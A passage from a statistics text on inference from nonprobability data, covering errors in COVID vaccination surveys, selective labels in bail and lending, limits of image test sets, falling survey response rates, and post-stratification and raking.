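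| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 every two weeks | 1,000 per wave |
| Source of respondents | Active Facebook users | Households with a phone number or email address on file | Panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party |
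| Overestimate in mid-May | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| Random sample with an error this large | About 8 | About 12 | About 135 |

The CDC revised its counts as late reports arrived, typically raising a day's first figure by about 5%. If the final counts were off by as much as that, the overestimates would be 14 to 20 points for Delphi–Facebook, 11 to 17 for Household Pulse and 1 to 7 for Axios–Ipsos. Uncertainty about the benchmark therefore cannot explain the two large surveys' errors. Axios–Ipsos's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while Household Pulse's missed it in almost every wave. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph.

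Both large surveys invited people at random, Delphi–Facebook from Facebook's users every day and the Census Bureau from the roughly 81% of households for which it had contact details. But these lists left people out, and most of the people invited did not respond. Ipsos, the polling company that ran the smallest survey, lent tablets to panel members without internet access, and about half of the people it invited took part.

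Weighting removed some of the resulting imbalance. People with no more than a high-school education were 39% of adults but only 14% of Household Pulse's respondents, and its weights corrected this exactly. Delphi–Facebook did not weight on education, so this group made up only 21% of its weighted sample. If vaccination rates by education level matched those in Household Pulse, this imbalance would account for about 3 of the 11 points by which Delphi–Facebook overestimated uptake in March. Household Pulse weighted on education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in May.

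Bradley and colleagues tested weighting more directly by applying Delphi–Facebook's age and gender weighting to one Axios–Ipsos wave from March. The error rose by 1 point, to an overestimate of about 2 points, still far below Delphi–Facebook's 11. In a separate test, removing the 21 respondents who had borrowed their tablets raised the estimate by half a point. Each change accounts for only a small part of the difference between the surveys. The remaining possible explanations include political party and rural residence, which neither large survey used for weighting, and differences in how people answered the question.

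A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small and medium-sized online polls, and two of them missed the official figure.

### Levels, trends and rankings

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who ran the Delphi–Facebook survey, responded in *Big data, big problems* (2021) to a draft of this analysis. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination but disputed that this made it nearly worthless. They had designed it to detect sudden rises in illness in individual cities, which requires many responses every day. A constant bias would cancel out in comparisons of one week with the next. For much of the pandemic, states where more respondents knew somebody ill also had higher official case rates.

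They made a similar argument about ranking the states by vaccination rate, which a government might do to decide where to send help. If a survey overestimates every state by 15 points, the ranking is still correct. In their published analysis, Bradley and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with the Kendall correlation, which is the share of state pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation between Delphi–Facebook and the CDC was only 0.31 in late March, so the survey put about 65% of pairs in the right order. By May it was 0.78, or 89% of pairs.

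Reinhart and Tibshirani thought the March ranking was poor mainly because most states then had vaccination rates between 20% and 40%, which made them hard to rank. To test this, they simulated random samples of the US population, using the CDC's figures as the true state rates, with 1,000 simulations for each sample size. Matching the survey's ranking on 27 March took a random sample of nearly 4,000 people, and even samples of 20,000 only just reached a correlation of 0.5. Matching the survey took more than 70,000 people earlier in the year and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. These numbers are well below the survey's 250,000 responses a week, so it still lost a lot of information about rankings to selection bias. But they are hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the effective sample size for the national vaccination rate, which the draft had put at 20.

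Their case on trends is less convincing, partly because of a model they built to show that the data defect correlation can rise even if nobody's willingness to respond changes. Half of the population is enthusiastic about vaccines, and the other half is always vaccinated at half the enthusiasts' rate. Enthusiasts respond to the survey 2% of the time and the others 0.5%, so enthusiasts make up 80% of respondents. When 20% of enthusiasts are vaccinated, the true overall rate is 15% and the survey finds 18%. When 80% of them are vaccinated, the true rate is 60%, the survey finds 72%, and the correlation is nearly three times as high, although response rates are the same.

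A rising correlation therefore does not prove that a survey is getting worse, as Bradley and colleagues also accept. But a survey can misstate a trend even when response behaviour stays fixed. In the same model, the true rate rises by 45 points and the survey's estimate by 54, an exaggeration of 20%. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys did exaggerate the rise in vaccination.

The same problem would arise in measuring the effect of the speech recogniser's noise filter, which helps older people more. If the developer switched it on for everyone and compared failure rates before and after, the rate would fall by 3.1 percentage points among all users but only about 1.4 among the 10,000 volunteers.

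Reinhart and Tibshirani's other main objection is that Meng's identity assumes the recorded values are correct, whereas people may say they are vaccinated when they are not. In one example, half of a population is vaccinated, and an interviewer questions a perfectly random sample so aggressively that everyone claims to be vaccinated. Calculating the data defect correlation from the resulting error would give a large value, even though there was no selection bias. In the second example, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and answer "no". The survey's estimate is then the correct 50%, and the calculated correlation is zero despite extreme selection.

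Question wording could have affected the comparison between the three surveys. Delphi–Facebook and Household Pulse asked people whether they had received a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of several answers. Unvaccinated people may have found it easier to be honest when they could say that a relative had been vaccinated. Nobody had tested the two wordings on the same population, so Reinhart and Tibshirani offered this only as a possibility. The effective sample sizes remain valid as measures of total error, but selection may not have caused all of that error.

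### India and Germany

Facebook also ran the survey in other countries. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared its results in India with official counts and with a telephone survey based on a random sample. The Facebook survey collected about 25,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points. Even after weighting, 74% of its respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. The telephone survey interviewed about 2,700 people a week and was off by 14 points, although its 55% response rate was similar to that of Axios–Ipsos. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey, so random sampling did not protect the smaller survey from serious bias.

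Yang and colleagues then calculated effective sizes for other estimands. In the table, relative change means the weekly change as a percentage of the previous week's level.

| Median error-based effective sample size | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination rate | 15 | 2 |
| Change from one week to the next | 10,113 | 1,922 |
| Relative change from one week to the next | 18,012 | 2,929 |
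| Gap between women and men | 1,999 | not calculated |

These results support Reinhart and Tibshirani's view that a survey can be poor for one purpose and useful for another. In their model, the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate, so it would get relative changes exactly right. The American survey also correctly found that more women than men were vaccinated, although its estimate of the gap was about 5 percentage points and the official figure was about 7.

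The large effective sizes for weekly change need some care, however, because the survey usually erred in the same direction and its errors accumulated. Official uptake in the United States rose by about 3.5 points a week, and a weekly error of 0.7 points is small enough to match the accuracy of a random sample of 10,000 people. But between 7 February and 15 May 2021, official uptake rose by 46 points and the survey's estimate rose by 56. Applying Yang and colleagues' formula to the change over the whole period gives an effective size of only about 38.

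Vaccine hesitancy has no official count, so they also tried to improve the survey's estimate of it by using the official vaccination rate. They used the Axios–Ipsos data to model the relationship between uptake and hesitancy, then used the model to predict hesitancy among people outside the sample. The median effective sample size rose from 13 to 7,896. But their benchmark was an Axios–Ipsos estimate that relied on the same model's predictions, so the two estimates would have agreed closely even if the model was wrong.

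Von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, compared 50 academic surveys from Germany with official vaccination rates, which gives a better idea of how common such errors are. The 34 surveys with usable estimates for people aged 18 to 59 had a median error of 9.8 points, and in 29 of them the confidence interval did not contain the official rate. All 50 surveys had estimates for people aged 60 and over, with a median error of 6.2 points.

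Most surveys early in the campaign underestimated vaccination, possibly because the first people eligible, such as care home residents, were hard to reach. Most later surveys overestimated it. Comparing an early survey with a later one would therefore probably have exaggerated the increase.

Among people aged 18 to 59, the most accurate surveys recruited a random sample and let people answer in more than one way, such as online or on paper. Their average error was 4 points. Online surveys of volunteers varied the most in accuracy. Some were among the most accurate of all, but a researcher could not have identified them without an official count. In the surveys that supplied weights, weighting reduced the average error from 11 to 9 points among younger adults and from 7 to 6 among older ones.

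As in the United States, some of the overestimate may come from people who falsely said they were vaccinated. Von Glasenapp cites a German experiment that supports this explanation. The official rates may also be too low. The Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency that published them, warned that some doctors had not reported all the vaccinations they gave.

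## The argument that scraped, administrative and volunteer data cannot support inference

Researchers found the errors in the vaccination surveys because governments had counted the vaccinations. Nobody keeps a comparable count of how often a speech recogniser fails, or of how many rejected borrowers would have repaid a loan. Without such a count, the case against generalising from a nonprobability sample has to rest on how units got into it. It can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

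1. Inference that uses no model of the outcome requires every unit in the target population to have a known inclusion probability above zero.
2. In scraped, administrative and volunteer data, the inclusion probabilities are unknown, and some of them are zero.
3. Nobody can recover these probabilities from the dataset alone.
4. So any inference from the dataset to the population rests on assumptions that the dataset cannot test.

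The argument's premises justify only the conclusion that scraped, administrative and volunteer data cannot support inference without assumptions or other data. Critics sometimes shorten this to the claim that such data cannot support inference at all.

### Known probabilities and outcome models

Known probabilities matter because the Horvitz–Thompson weights are the only ones that give the right total on average for every possible pattern of outcomes. For a particular pattern, an analyst may not need to know the probabilities. If every user of the speech recogniser had the same 2% chance of volunteering, the volunteers' failure rate would be an unbiased estimate, even if nobody knew that chance. Zhang (2018), in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*, gives the more general condition that the data defect correlation is zero, in which case the dataset's average equals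 the population's. Some people can even have no chance of inclusion, provided their outcomes are on average like everyone else's. An analyst can also leave inclusion aside and take the model-based approach.

This objection is fair against anyone who thinks inference requires known inclusion probabilities. But these alternatives all assume something about people whose outcomes nobody has observed. The analyst has to defend that assumption again for each new question, whereas correct inclusion probabilities, as Zhang notes, work for any outcome. For example, the recogniser might fail for its volunteers at a typical rate, but the volunteers might be unusually patient. Their data would then give a good estimate of the failure rate but a poor estimate of how many people give up after a failure.

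### How pages get into a scraped dataset

Foerderer (2023), in *Should we trust web scraped data?*, divides scraping into indexing, which compiles a list of page addresses, and fetching, which downloads the content at each address. Many websites do not publish a full list of their pages, so researchers search for keywords or follow links. Foerderer tried both methods on an online store for computer games and compared the results with the owner's records. A search for "racing" missed 46.0% of the store's racing games. A program that started from the best-selling racing game and followed recommendations for similar games missed 77.4%. It could not find games that no chain of recommendations led to. Both methods favoured games with better ratings and more reviews.

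Some content disappears before a program can fetch it. A question-and-answer site gave Foerderer records of every answer posted in the first two weeks of June 2023, including when each was posted and when any were removed. Scraping each answer ten minutes after it appeared would have missed 2.1% of them, and scraping after eight hours would have missed 5.4%. The remaining answers were longer and had higher ratings, perhaps because moderators had deleted the worst ones. A 5% loss would hardly matter for many purposes, but it could matter a great deal to a developer building a detector of bad answers.

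Websites also show different content to different visitors. Foerderer ran several copies of a scraper at the same time on a video platform, searching for the same six popular terms. Changing the browser from Chrome to Safari left 70.3% of the original videos in the results. Changing the language to Spanish left 73.7%, and changing the apparent location from Los Angeles to each of three other American cities left between 62% and 69%. Each setting had only one scraper, so part of the difference may be ordinary variation between searches. Even so, a video's inclusion probability depended on a ranking system the researcher could not inspect.

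Developers then filter what they have downloaded. If the speech recogniser's developer discards every recording on which two transcribers disagree, the test set will lose most of the hardest recordings. The developer knows this rule, but other losses go unrecorded. Huang and Lam (2025), in *PRITES*, point out that standard scraping tools usually throw away the original pages and the record of failed requests after extracting the desired values. Someone who receives the finished dataset may therefore be unable to tell how many pages the scraper failed to retrieve.

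Researchers can sometimes avoid these problems. Some websites number their pages in a regular pattern, which Foerderer suggests researchers can use to reconstruct the missing index. Drawing numbers from it at random would give every page the same known chance of selection. The result would be a probability sample of the site's pages, which is enough if those pages are the target population. If the target is people, even a complete copy of the site is not enough. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers can sometimes obtain what amounts to a census of a platform and still not know how its users differ from the wider population. A file of posts also overrepresents people who post more, and researchers cannot always tell which posts came from the same person.

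### Administrative records and selective labels

Administrative data cover the people an institution deals with under its own rules. An insurer's claims file omits people without a policy and illnesses for which nobody made a claim, so both have an inclusion probability of zero. The analyst can tell who is missing more easily than with scraped data, because the rules are often written down.

A harder problem arises when the institution has a record of everyone but sees the outcome only for some. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Judges release the people they consider safe, so the known outcomes come disproportionately from low-risk defendants. In New Hampshire, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert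 consistency* (2018), a defendant may be ineligible for release after an arrest for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order, so the chance of observing that defendant's outcome can be zero by law.

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X$ the recorded characteristics and $D = 1$ a decision to release. The developer wants $P(Y \mid X)$, but a model trained on released defendants estimates $P(Y \mid X, D = 1)$. These differ if the judge reacted to something that affects the outcome but is missing from the file, such as the defendant's behaviour in court. Testing the model on the same records has the same flaw, because it measures error only among people whom earlier decisions let into the data, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains for bank loans. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) makes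 the general point that the data for evaluating a new way of making decisions come from the old way it is supposed to improve on.

Medical researchers have called a version of this problem verification bias since at least the 1980s. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they suspect of having the disease, so a study restricted to tested patients can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the problem for programs that use an electrocardiogram to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.

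Researchers can rarely measure the resulting bias, because doing so requires somebody to make decisions at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants whom Monedo had accepted in the usual way. By the formula for error-based effective sample size, those 39,579 loans were about as informative about the default rate among all applicants as three loans made at random.

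Such data can also make tests of a model misleading. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues evaluated a credit-scoring model on previously accepted applicants and estimated that 1.4% of the people it ranked as safest would default. Among applicants in general, 21% of those it ranked as safest defaulted. The comparison is artificial, but it shows how much a lender could underestimate defaults by testing a model only on customers chosen by an earlier version.

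If a single scoring model makes every lending decision from recorded characteristics, the lender can determine exactly which applicants would be accepted. But applicants below the cut-off have an acceptance probability of zero, so weighting the accepted applicants cannot make up for their absence, and the lender has to extrapolate to riskier applicants. When staff overrule the model for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment over an old debt, the acceptance probabilities are no longer known either. Selection also depends on applicants' choices. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that repayment is observed only if the lender approves the loan and the applicant then accepts the terms.

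Differences in leniency between judges can sometimes partly solve the problem of unseen outcomes for detained defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the defendants whom lenient judges released and use a model to select which of them to detain, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They can then compare how many defendants failed to appear under the model's releases and under the stricter judge's, without guessing any unseen outcomes. The comparison is fair only if the judges saw similar defendants, and it doesn't cover people whom even the lenient judges would have detained.

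### Volunteers and what a dataset reveals about its own selection

People choose for themselves whether to volunteer, and nobody else controls that choice. They have to hear about the project, have a suitable device, and care enough to take part. In the earlier example of 10,000 volunteers for the speech recogniser, about one in 600 older users took part, compared with about one in 74 younger users. The developer can calculate these rates because every user's age is on file, but cannot tell whether, among people of the same age, those for whom the recogniser fails are less likely to volunteer.

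Of the volunteers who matched the population by age, 3,000 were over 60. The next table shows two possible populations of older users that would have produced exactly the same recordings.

| | Failure does not affect volunteering | Failure discourages volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Older users for whom the recogniser fails | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| Of these, volunteers | 360 (1%) | 360 (0.6%) |
| Older users for whom it works | 264,000 | 240,000 |
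| Of these, volunteers | 2,640 (1%) | 2,640 (1.1%) |
| Failure rate among older volunteers | 12% | 12% |
| Failure rate among all older users | 12% | 20% |

Neither more recordings from the same process nor a cleverer analysis would help the developer choose between the columns, because the data are identical under both. Including the younger users, the overall failure rate is 7.1% if the left-hand column is true and 9.5% if the right-hand column is true.

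Zhang makes the same point algebraically. Without other information, an analyst can check a set of estimated inclusion probabilities $\hat{p}_i$ in only two ways. The sum of $1/\hat{p}_i$ over the dataset should equal the size of the population, and the sum of $\hat{p}_i$ over the population should equal the size of the dataset. If the analyst assigns each of the million users a probability of 1%, the 10,000 volunteers have weights of 100, which add up to a million, and the million probabilities of 0.01 add up to 10,000. Both checks pass whatever the true probabilities are. They also pass if the analyst does this separately for each age group.

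In practice, analysts can also use a census or a second survey that records the same characteristics, and the usual repair methods depend on such sources. Comparing the dataset with one of these sources shows how selection varies with age, region or anything else that both record. But in the example above, the developer already knows every user's age and still cannot tell which column is true. Zhang concludes that a second probability sample that does not record the outcome can supply missing population totals but does not make the underlying assumptions any weaker.

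A characteristic left out of the weighting can provide some evidence. If the developer knows how many users have a poor microphone, and poor microphones cause failures, it is reassuring when the weighted volunteer data match that number. However, a characteristic that predicts failures well should be included in the weighting, and the match is then automatic and provides no evidence. Zhang calls this a dilemma, because the best model for estimation leaves the analyst with less to check it against.

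### Goldman and Tsotsos on image test sets

The most ambitious version of the argument concerns computer vision. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that a held-out set of images generally cannot show that a system is safe enough to use. They have in mind demanding uses such as driving, where one standard they cite allows a road vehicle no more than one failure in 100 million hours. The best classifiers they discuss had an error rate of about 1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, even when allowed five guesses per image.

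Under this argument, most image datasets are quota samples. Their makers choose categories, and sometimes a number of images for each, then fill them with images from search engines or their own cameras. Controlling for lighting, skin tone or weather adds categories, but an unknown process still determines which images end up in each one.

Let $N$ be the number of images in the target population, $n$ the number in the test set, and $\rho$ the data defect correlation between an image's inclusion and the classifier's success on it. Squaring Meng's identity and averaging gives the mean squared error of the measured accuracy:

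$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}(\rho^2) \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2.$$

Goldman and Tsotsos do not know the true accuracy, so they set $\sigma^2$ to 1/4, its largest possible value, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50%. For a test set smaller than half the population, they also use the limit

$$\mathbb{E}(\rho^2) \le \frac{n}{N-n}.$$

Substituting this limit into the formula cancels $n$ and leaves an upper bound of about 1/4 on the mean squared error, or 50 percentage points on the typical error. This bound is too wide to be useful for evaluating the classifier, and adding more images to the test set does not narrow it.

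Goldman and Tsotsos give a numerical example in which the test set contains half of all the images in the population and the correlation is 0.1, which social scientists would call small. The mean squared error is then at most 1/400, and the typical error at most 5 percentage points, as it would be for a random sample of 100 images. They infer that a tester who wants to be within 5 points of the truth must sample at least half of the population, which is $5 \times 10^{19}$ images if the population has $10^{20}$.

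They next ask whether statistical adjustment could rescue such a test set, and list four conditions for it:

- Known characteristics of an image fully determine its inclusion probability.
- Every image has some chance of inclusion.
- Given those characteristics, images enter the dataset independently of one another.
- A census or a good random sample records the same characteristics for the population.

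They consider independence the least important condition. Nobody knows which characteristics determine whether an image ends up in a dataset, and an image that is not on the internet cannot enter a web-scraped one. The last condition is the biggest obstacle in their view, because computer vision has no census of images to adjust to. They conclude that there is "little statistical foundation for evaluating models using withheld test sets", except in the few domains where a random sample is possible. They recommend judging a system by how it reaches its decisions, and not using it where safety is critical until people understand the reasons for those decisions.

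The numerical example does not support the claim about sampling half the population. It takes a correlation of 0.1 from a very large test set and applies it to smaller ones. But under the limit that Goldman and Tsotsos themselves use, the correlation cannot be 0.1 if the test set contains less than about 1% of the population. For a billion images out of $10^{20}$, it cannot exceed about 0.000003.

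In the example, half the population is sampled, the true accuracy is 50% and the correlation is 0.1. The measured accuracy is then 55%, so easy images (those the classifier gets right) are 1.22 times as likely as hard ones to enter the test set. The table shows what happens in smaller test sets if the correlation stays at 0.1, and if the ratio stays at 1.22 instead.

| Share of population in the test set | Measured accuracy with the correlation held at 0.1 | Measured accuracy with the same preference for easy images | Correlation with the same preference |
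|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 0.100 |
| 10% | 65% | 55% | 0.033 |
| 1% | 99.7% | 55% | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 208% | 55% | 0.003 |

An accuracy of 208% is meaningless. If the sample favors easy images to the same degree, the error is 5 percentage points at every sample size. A sample of a billion images would have the same error as one of $5 \times 10^{19}$, and both would be as accurate as a random sample of 100. Goldman and Tsotsos are therefore right that more data does not cure bias, and their corrected example supports this better because even collecting half of all the images in the population would not reduce the error.

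The identity alone cannot show that the bias is large, because nobody has measured the correlation for image datasets. Goldman and Tsotsos admit this but still think measured performance is likely to be far from the truth. Part of their evidence comes from surveys such as Delphi–Facebook, but people deciding whether to answer a survey is a different process from a search engine ranking photographs. They also cite classifiers that did worse on images from other datasets. Those results show that the choice of dataset matters, but they compare one nonprobability sample with another, so they cannot show how far either is from the images a system will be used on. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves call for experiments that compare random and nonrandom test sets.

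Two of their other claims need qualifying. Under Zhang's weaker condition, the absence of images that never reach the internet does no harm if the classifier handles them as well as similar images that do. Random sampling looks unworkable partly because they define the population as every image that could reach the classifier. An operator can sample the images that do reach it, as with the chatbot requests described earlier, although for a safety-critical system that evidence comes later than one would want.

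Their argument is strongest where they apply it, to systems that must almost never fail. Suppose an image classifier may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. A random sample of about 30,000 images with no errors would show, with 95% confidence, that it meets this limit. Suppose also that one image in 1,000 is of a kind that people never post online, and that the classifier fails on all of them. Its failure rate is then at least ten times the limit, yet a web-scraped test set of any size would contain none of those failures. A bias of a tenth of a percentage point, negligible in an opinion poll, is enough to make this unsafe classifier look safe. It's less clear that inspecting the classifier's reasoning would solve the problem, since an inspector can examine it on only some images and would have to generalise from those.

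### Conclusions that need no assumption about selection

The argument's final step, that any inference rests on untestable assumptions, is strictly speaking too strong, because an analyst can report a range that covers every possibility. Suppose a lender accepts 30% of applicants and 39% of those accepted default. These defaults amount to 11.7% of all applicants, so the overall rate is 11.7% if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted and 81.7% if all of them would have. The true rate must lie between these two figures, whatever the reasons for rejection.

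Some recent work on selective labels takes this approach. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who may have seen information missing from the records, and derives only partial answers about how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. It gets a single answer only by assuming that selection is ignorable and that everyone had some chance of an observed outcome. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range for the average loss in the worst cases, and identifies which missing outcomes would narrow that range most per dollar spent collecting them.

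For a yes-or-no outcome, the range of possible population rates is as wide as the unobserved share of the population. An administrative dataset with outcomes for 80% of people leaves a range of 20 percentage points, which may be enough to rule out some decisions. For the 10,000 volunteers out of a million users, the possible failure rates run from 0.06% to 99.06%. Scraped datasets usually cover a far smaller share of their population, so the range is nearly 0% to 100%. The argument should therefore conclude that any inference narrower than this range rests on assumptions that the dataset cannot test. Other data may be able to test them. Zhang describes a direct test in which researchers draw a random sample of people outside the dataset, observe their outcomes, and compare their average with the dataset's.

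### Surveys that lose their known probabilities

Defenders of nonprobability data often reply that probability surveys no longer meet the standard either, because so many people do not answer. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 92% of the 5,602 panel members sampled for an August 2026 survey answered. But only 12% of the people Pew had approached to recruit the panel responded, 74% of those invited to join agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

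Government surveys have higher response rates, but theirs are falling too. The Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate, had a response rate of 64% in November 2025, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* Under US government standards, agencies must plan a study of possible bias when they expect a rate below 80%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates* maintains that the survey's estimates have remained reliable but warns that further decline would gradually make real changes harder to detect. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Bureau had met its precision goals, which do not cover bias, but that falling response put the quality of the jobs data at risk.

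The objection holds against anyone who treats a survey with a 3% response rate as free of assumptions. Pew knows the chance that a household was invited, but not the chance that an invited person would join, stay and answer. It corrects for this by weighting, which assumes that selection is ignorable, as an analyst of volunteer data also does. Without that assumption, the possible range for the share of the population answering yes to a yes-or-no question would be about 97 percentage points wide.

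Random invitations still give Pew some advantages. The postal list it uses covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, so nearly everyone had some chance of an invitation, and nobody could join without one. Pew also knows how many people it approached, which is often unknown for a scraped dataset, and it can follow up with those who did not answer. These advantages reduce what Pew has to assume, but they don't guarantee a small bias.

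Response rates alone are also a poor guide to bias. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes this point on its page of survey response rates, citing a 2008 meta-analysis. Among the vaccination surveys, the Indian telephone survey and Axios–Ipsos had similar response rates but very different errors. A 3% response rate therefore does not prove that Pew's estimates are wrong, and by the same reasoning, unknown inclusion probabilities do not prove that an estimate from volunteers is wrong.

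Falling survey response rates are a problem for nonprobability data too, because correcting such data requires population totals, and surveys supply some of them. Pew weights its panel partly by how many Americans do volunteer work, because people who volunteer may also be more willing to answer surveys. That figure comes from a supplement to the Current Population Survey.

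## Weighting, post-stratification and calibration

Pew weights its panel to match the American population, and an analyst can do the same with people who volunteered for a dataset. The developer of the speech recogniser knows that 5% of the 10,000 volunteers are over 60, compared with 30% of all users, and so can give each older volunteer more weight. Statisticians have several methods for doing this, which use different information. Some work better than others with small groups, but they all depend on the same three conditions.

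### The conditions behind every adjustment

Auxiliary variables are characteristics, such as age, that the analyst knows for both the dataset and the population. Selection is ignorable if, among units with the same auxiliary variables, being in the dataset is unrelated to the outcome. Let $I$ equal 1 for a unit in the dataset and 0 otherwise, and let $x$ stand for its auxiliary variables and $y$ for its outcome. Ignorable selection then means

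$$P(I = 1 \mid x, y) = P(I = 1 \mid x).$$

Positivity is also necessary, meaning that $P(I = 1 \mid x)$ must be above zero for every $x$ that occurs in the population. Finally, the analyst needs population figures for the auxiliary variables, from a census, an institution's records or a good random sample. The source has to define the variables as the dataset does.

Pfeffermann and Sverchkov (2025), in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*, use Bayes' rule to relate the outcomes in the dataset to those in the population:

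$$f(y \mid x, I = 1) = \frac{P(I = 1 \mid x, y)}{P(I = 1 \mid x)}\; f(y \mid x).$$

The left-hand side describes outcomes in the dataset, and $f(y \mid x)$ describes outcomes in the population. They are the same only if the fraction equals 1 for every outcome, which is the definition of ignorable selection. Researchers cannot test this from the dataset, because it shows only the product on the right, not the two factors. In the earlier example of 3,000 older volunteers, a failure rate of 12% could be 1 × 12% or 0.6 × 20%.

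Other data can provide a partial check. Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, suggests finding a variable that resembles the outcome and appears in both the dataset and a random sample. The recogniser's developer might ask the volunteers and the people in the random sample whether they have ever given up on a voice assistant. If 30% of older people in the random sample say yes, but only 15% of older volunteers do, age alone does not account for who volunteers. Similar percentages would be encouraging but would not prove that selection is ignorable for the recogniser's failures.

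Positivity is harder to satisfy than it looks. A recording app that runs only on recent phones violates it by excluding everyone with an older phone. Wu describes a milder case, in which researchers recruit volunteers from visitors to a city's main shopping centres. Most adults will not visit during the study, but positivity still holds if the visitors are in effect a random sample of adults, because everyone then had some chance of taking part. That is a strong assumption, since some people are housebound.

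### Post-stratification and its cost in precision

In post-stratification, the analyst divides the dataset into groups, averages the outcome within each group, and combines the averages in the groups' population proportions:

$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\bar{y}_g.$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ in the population and $\bar{y}_g$ is the group's average in the dataset. This is Neyman's stratified estimator, except that the data from each group are not a random sample.

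The recogniser fails for 20% of the 500 older volunteers and 5% of the 9,500 younger ones. The raw failure rate is 5.75%, and post-stratifying by age gives

$$0.3 \times 20\% + 0.7 \times 5\% = 9.5\%,$$

which is the true rate. Each older volunteer has a weight of 300,000/500 = 600, and each younger one a weight of 700,000/9,500 = 73.7.

Such unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The Kish effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, measures the loss:

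$$n_{\text{Kish}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000^2}{500 \times 600^2 + 9{,}500 \times 73.7^2} \approx 4{,}300.$$

The weighted sample of 10,000 is therefore about as precise as an unweighted sample of 4,300 if outcomes vary equally in all groups, as the formula assumes. Here they vary more among older people, who carry the largest weights, so more precision is lost. The standard error is 0.56 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of about 2,750, and the 95% interval runs from 8.4% to 10.6%.

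Now suppose again that the older volunteers are unusually easy to understand, with a failure rate of 12% instead of 20%. Post-stratification gives

$$0.3 \times 12\% + 0.7 \times 5\% = 7.1\%,$$

with an interval of about 6.2% to 8.0%, which misses the true rate of 9.5%. The Kish size is still 4,300, but the error-based effective sample size is only about 150. Adjusting for age still helped, since the raw rate would have been 5.35%.

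Using more auxiliary variables makes ignorable selection more plausible, because people in the same group then have more in common, but it also makes the groups smaller. If the developer divides users by age, sex, ten regions and five types of device, the 500 older volunteers are split among 100 groups, an average of five per group. Some groups will probably be empty, and post-stratification then has no sample average to use for them.

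Very small groups also produce very large weights. If only five of the 10,000 volunteers were older, each of those five would have a weight of 60,000, and the Kish size would be 55. Analysts often cap such weights, which improves precision but brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

### Raking and calibration weighting

Raking weights a dataset to match population totals for several variables without dividing it into every combination of them. It is useful when the analyst knows how many users are over 60 and how many have a poor microphone, but not how many are in both groups. The analyst scales the weights to match the age totals, scales them again to match the microphone totals, and repeats until the weighted data match both.

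Suppose 200,000 of the million users have poor microphones, as do 100 of the 500 older volunteers and 950 of the 9,500 younger ones. The table shows the weighted totals after each step.

| | Over 60 | 60 or under | Poor microphone | Good microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 300,000 | 700,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| After matching age | 300,000 | 700,000 | 130,000 | 870,000 |
| After matching microphones | 313,000 | 687,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
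| After matching age again | 300,000 | 700,000 | 198,200 | 801,800 |

After one more adjustment for microphones, the age totals are off by only about 300 people. The resulting weights are correct only if each person's probability of inclusion is the product of a factor for age and a factor for microphone. If older people with poor microphones are especially reluctant to volunteer, raking will give them too little weight even though the age and microphone totals all match.

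Raking is one form of calibration weighting, in which the analyst starts from some initial weights and changes them as little as possible so that

$$\sum_{i \in A} w_i x_i = T_x,$$

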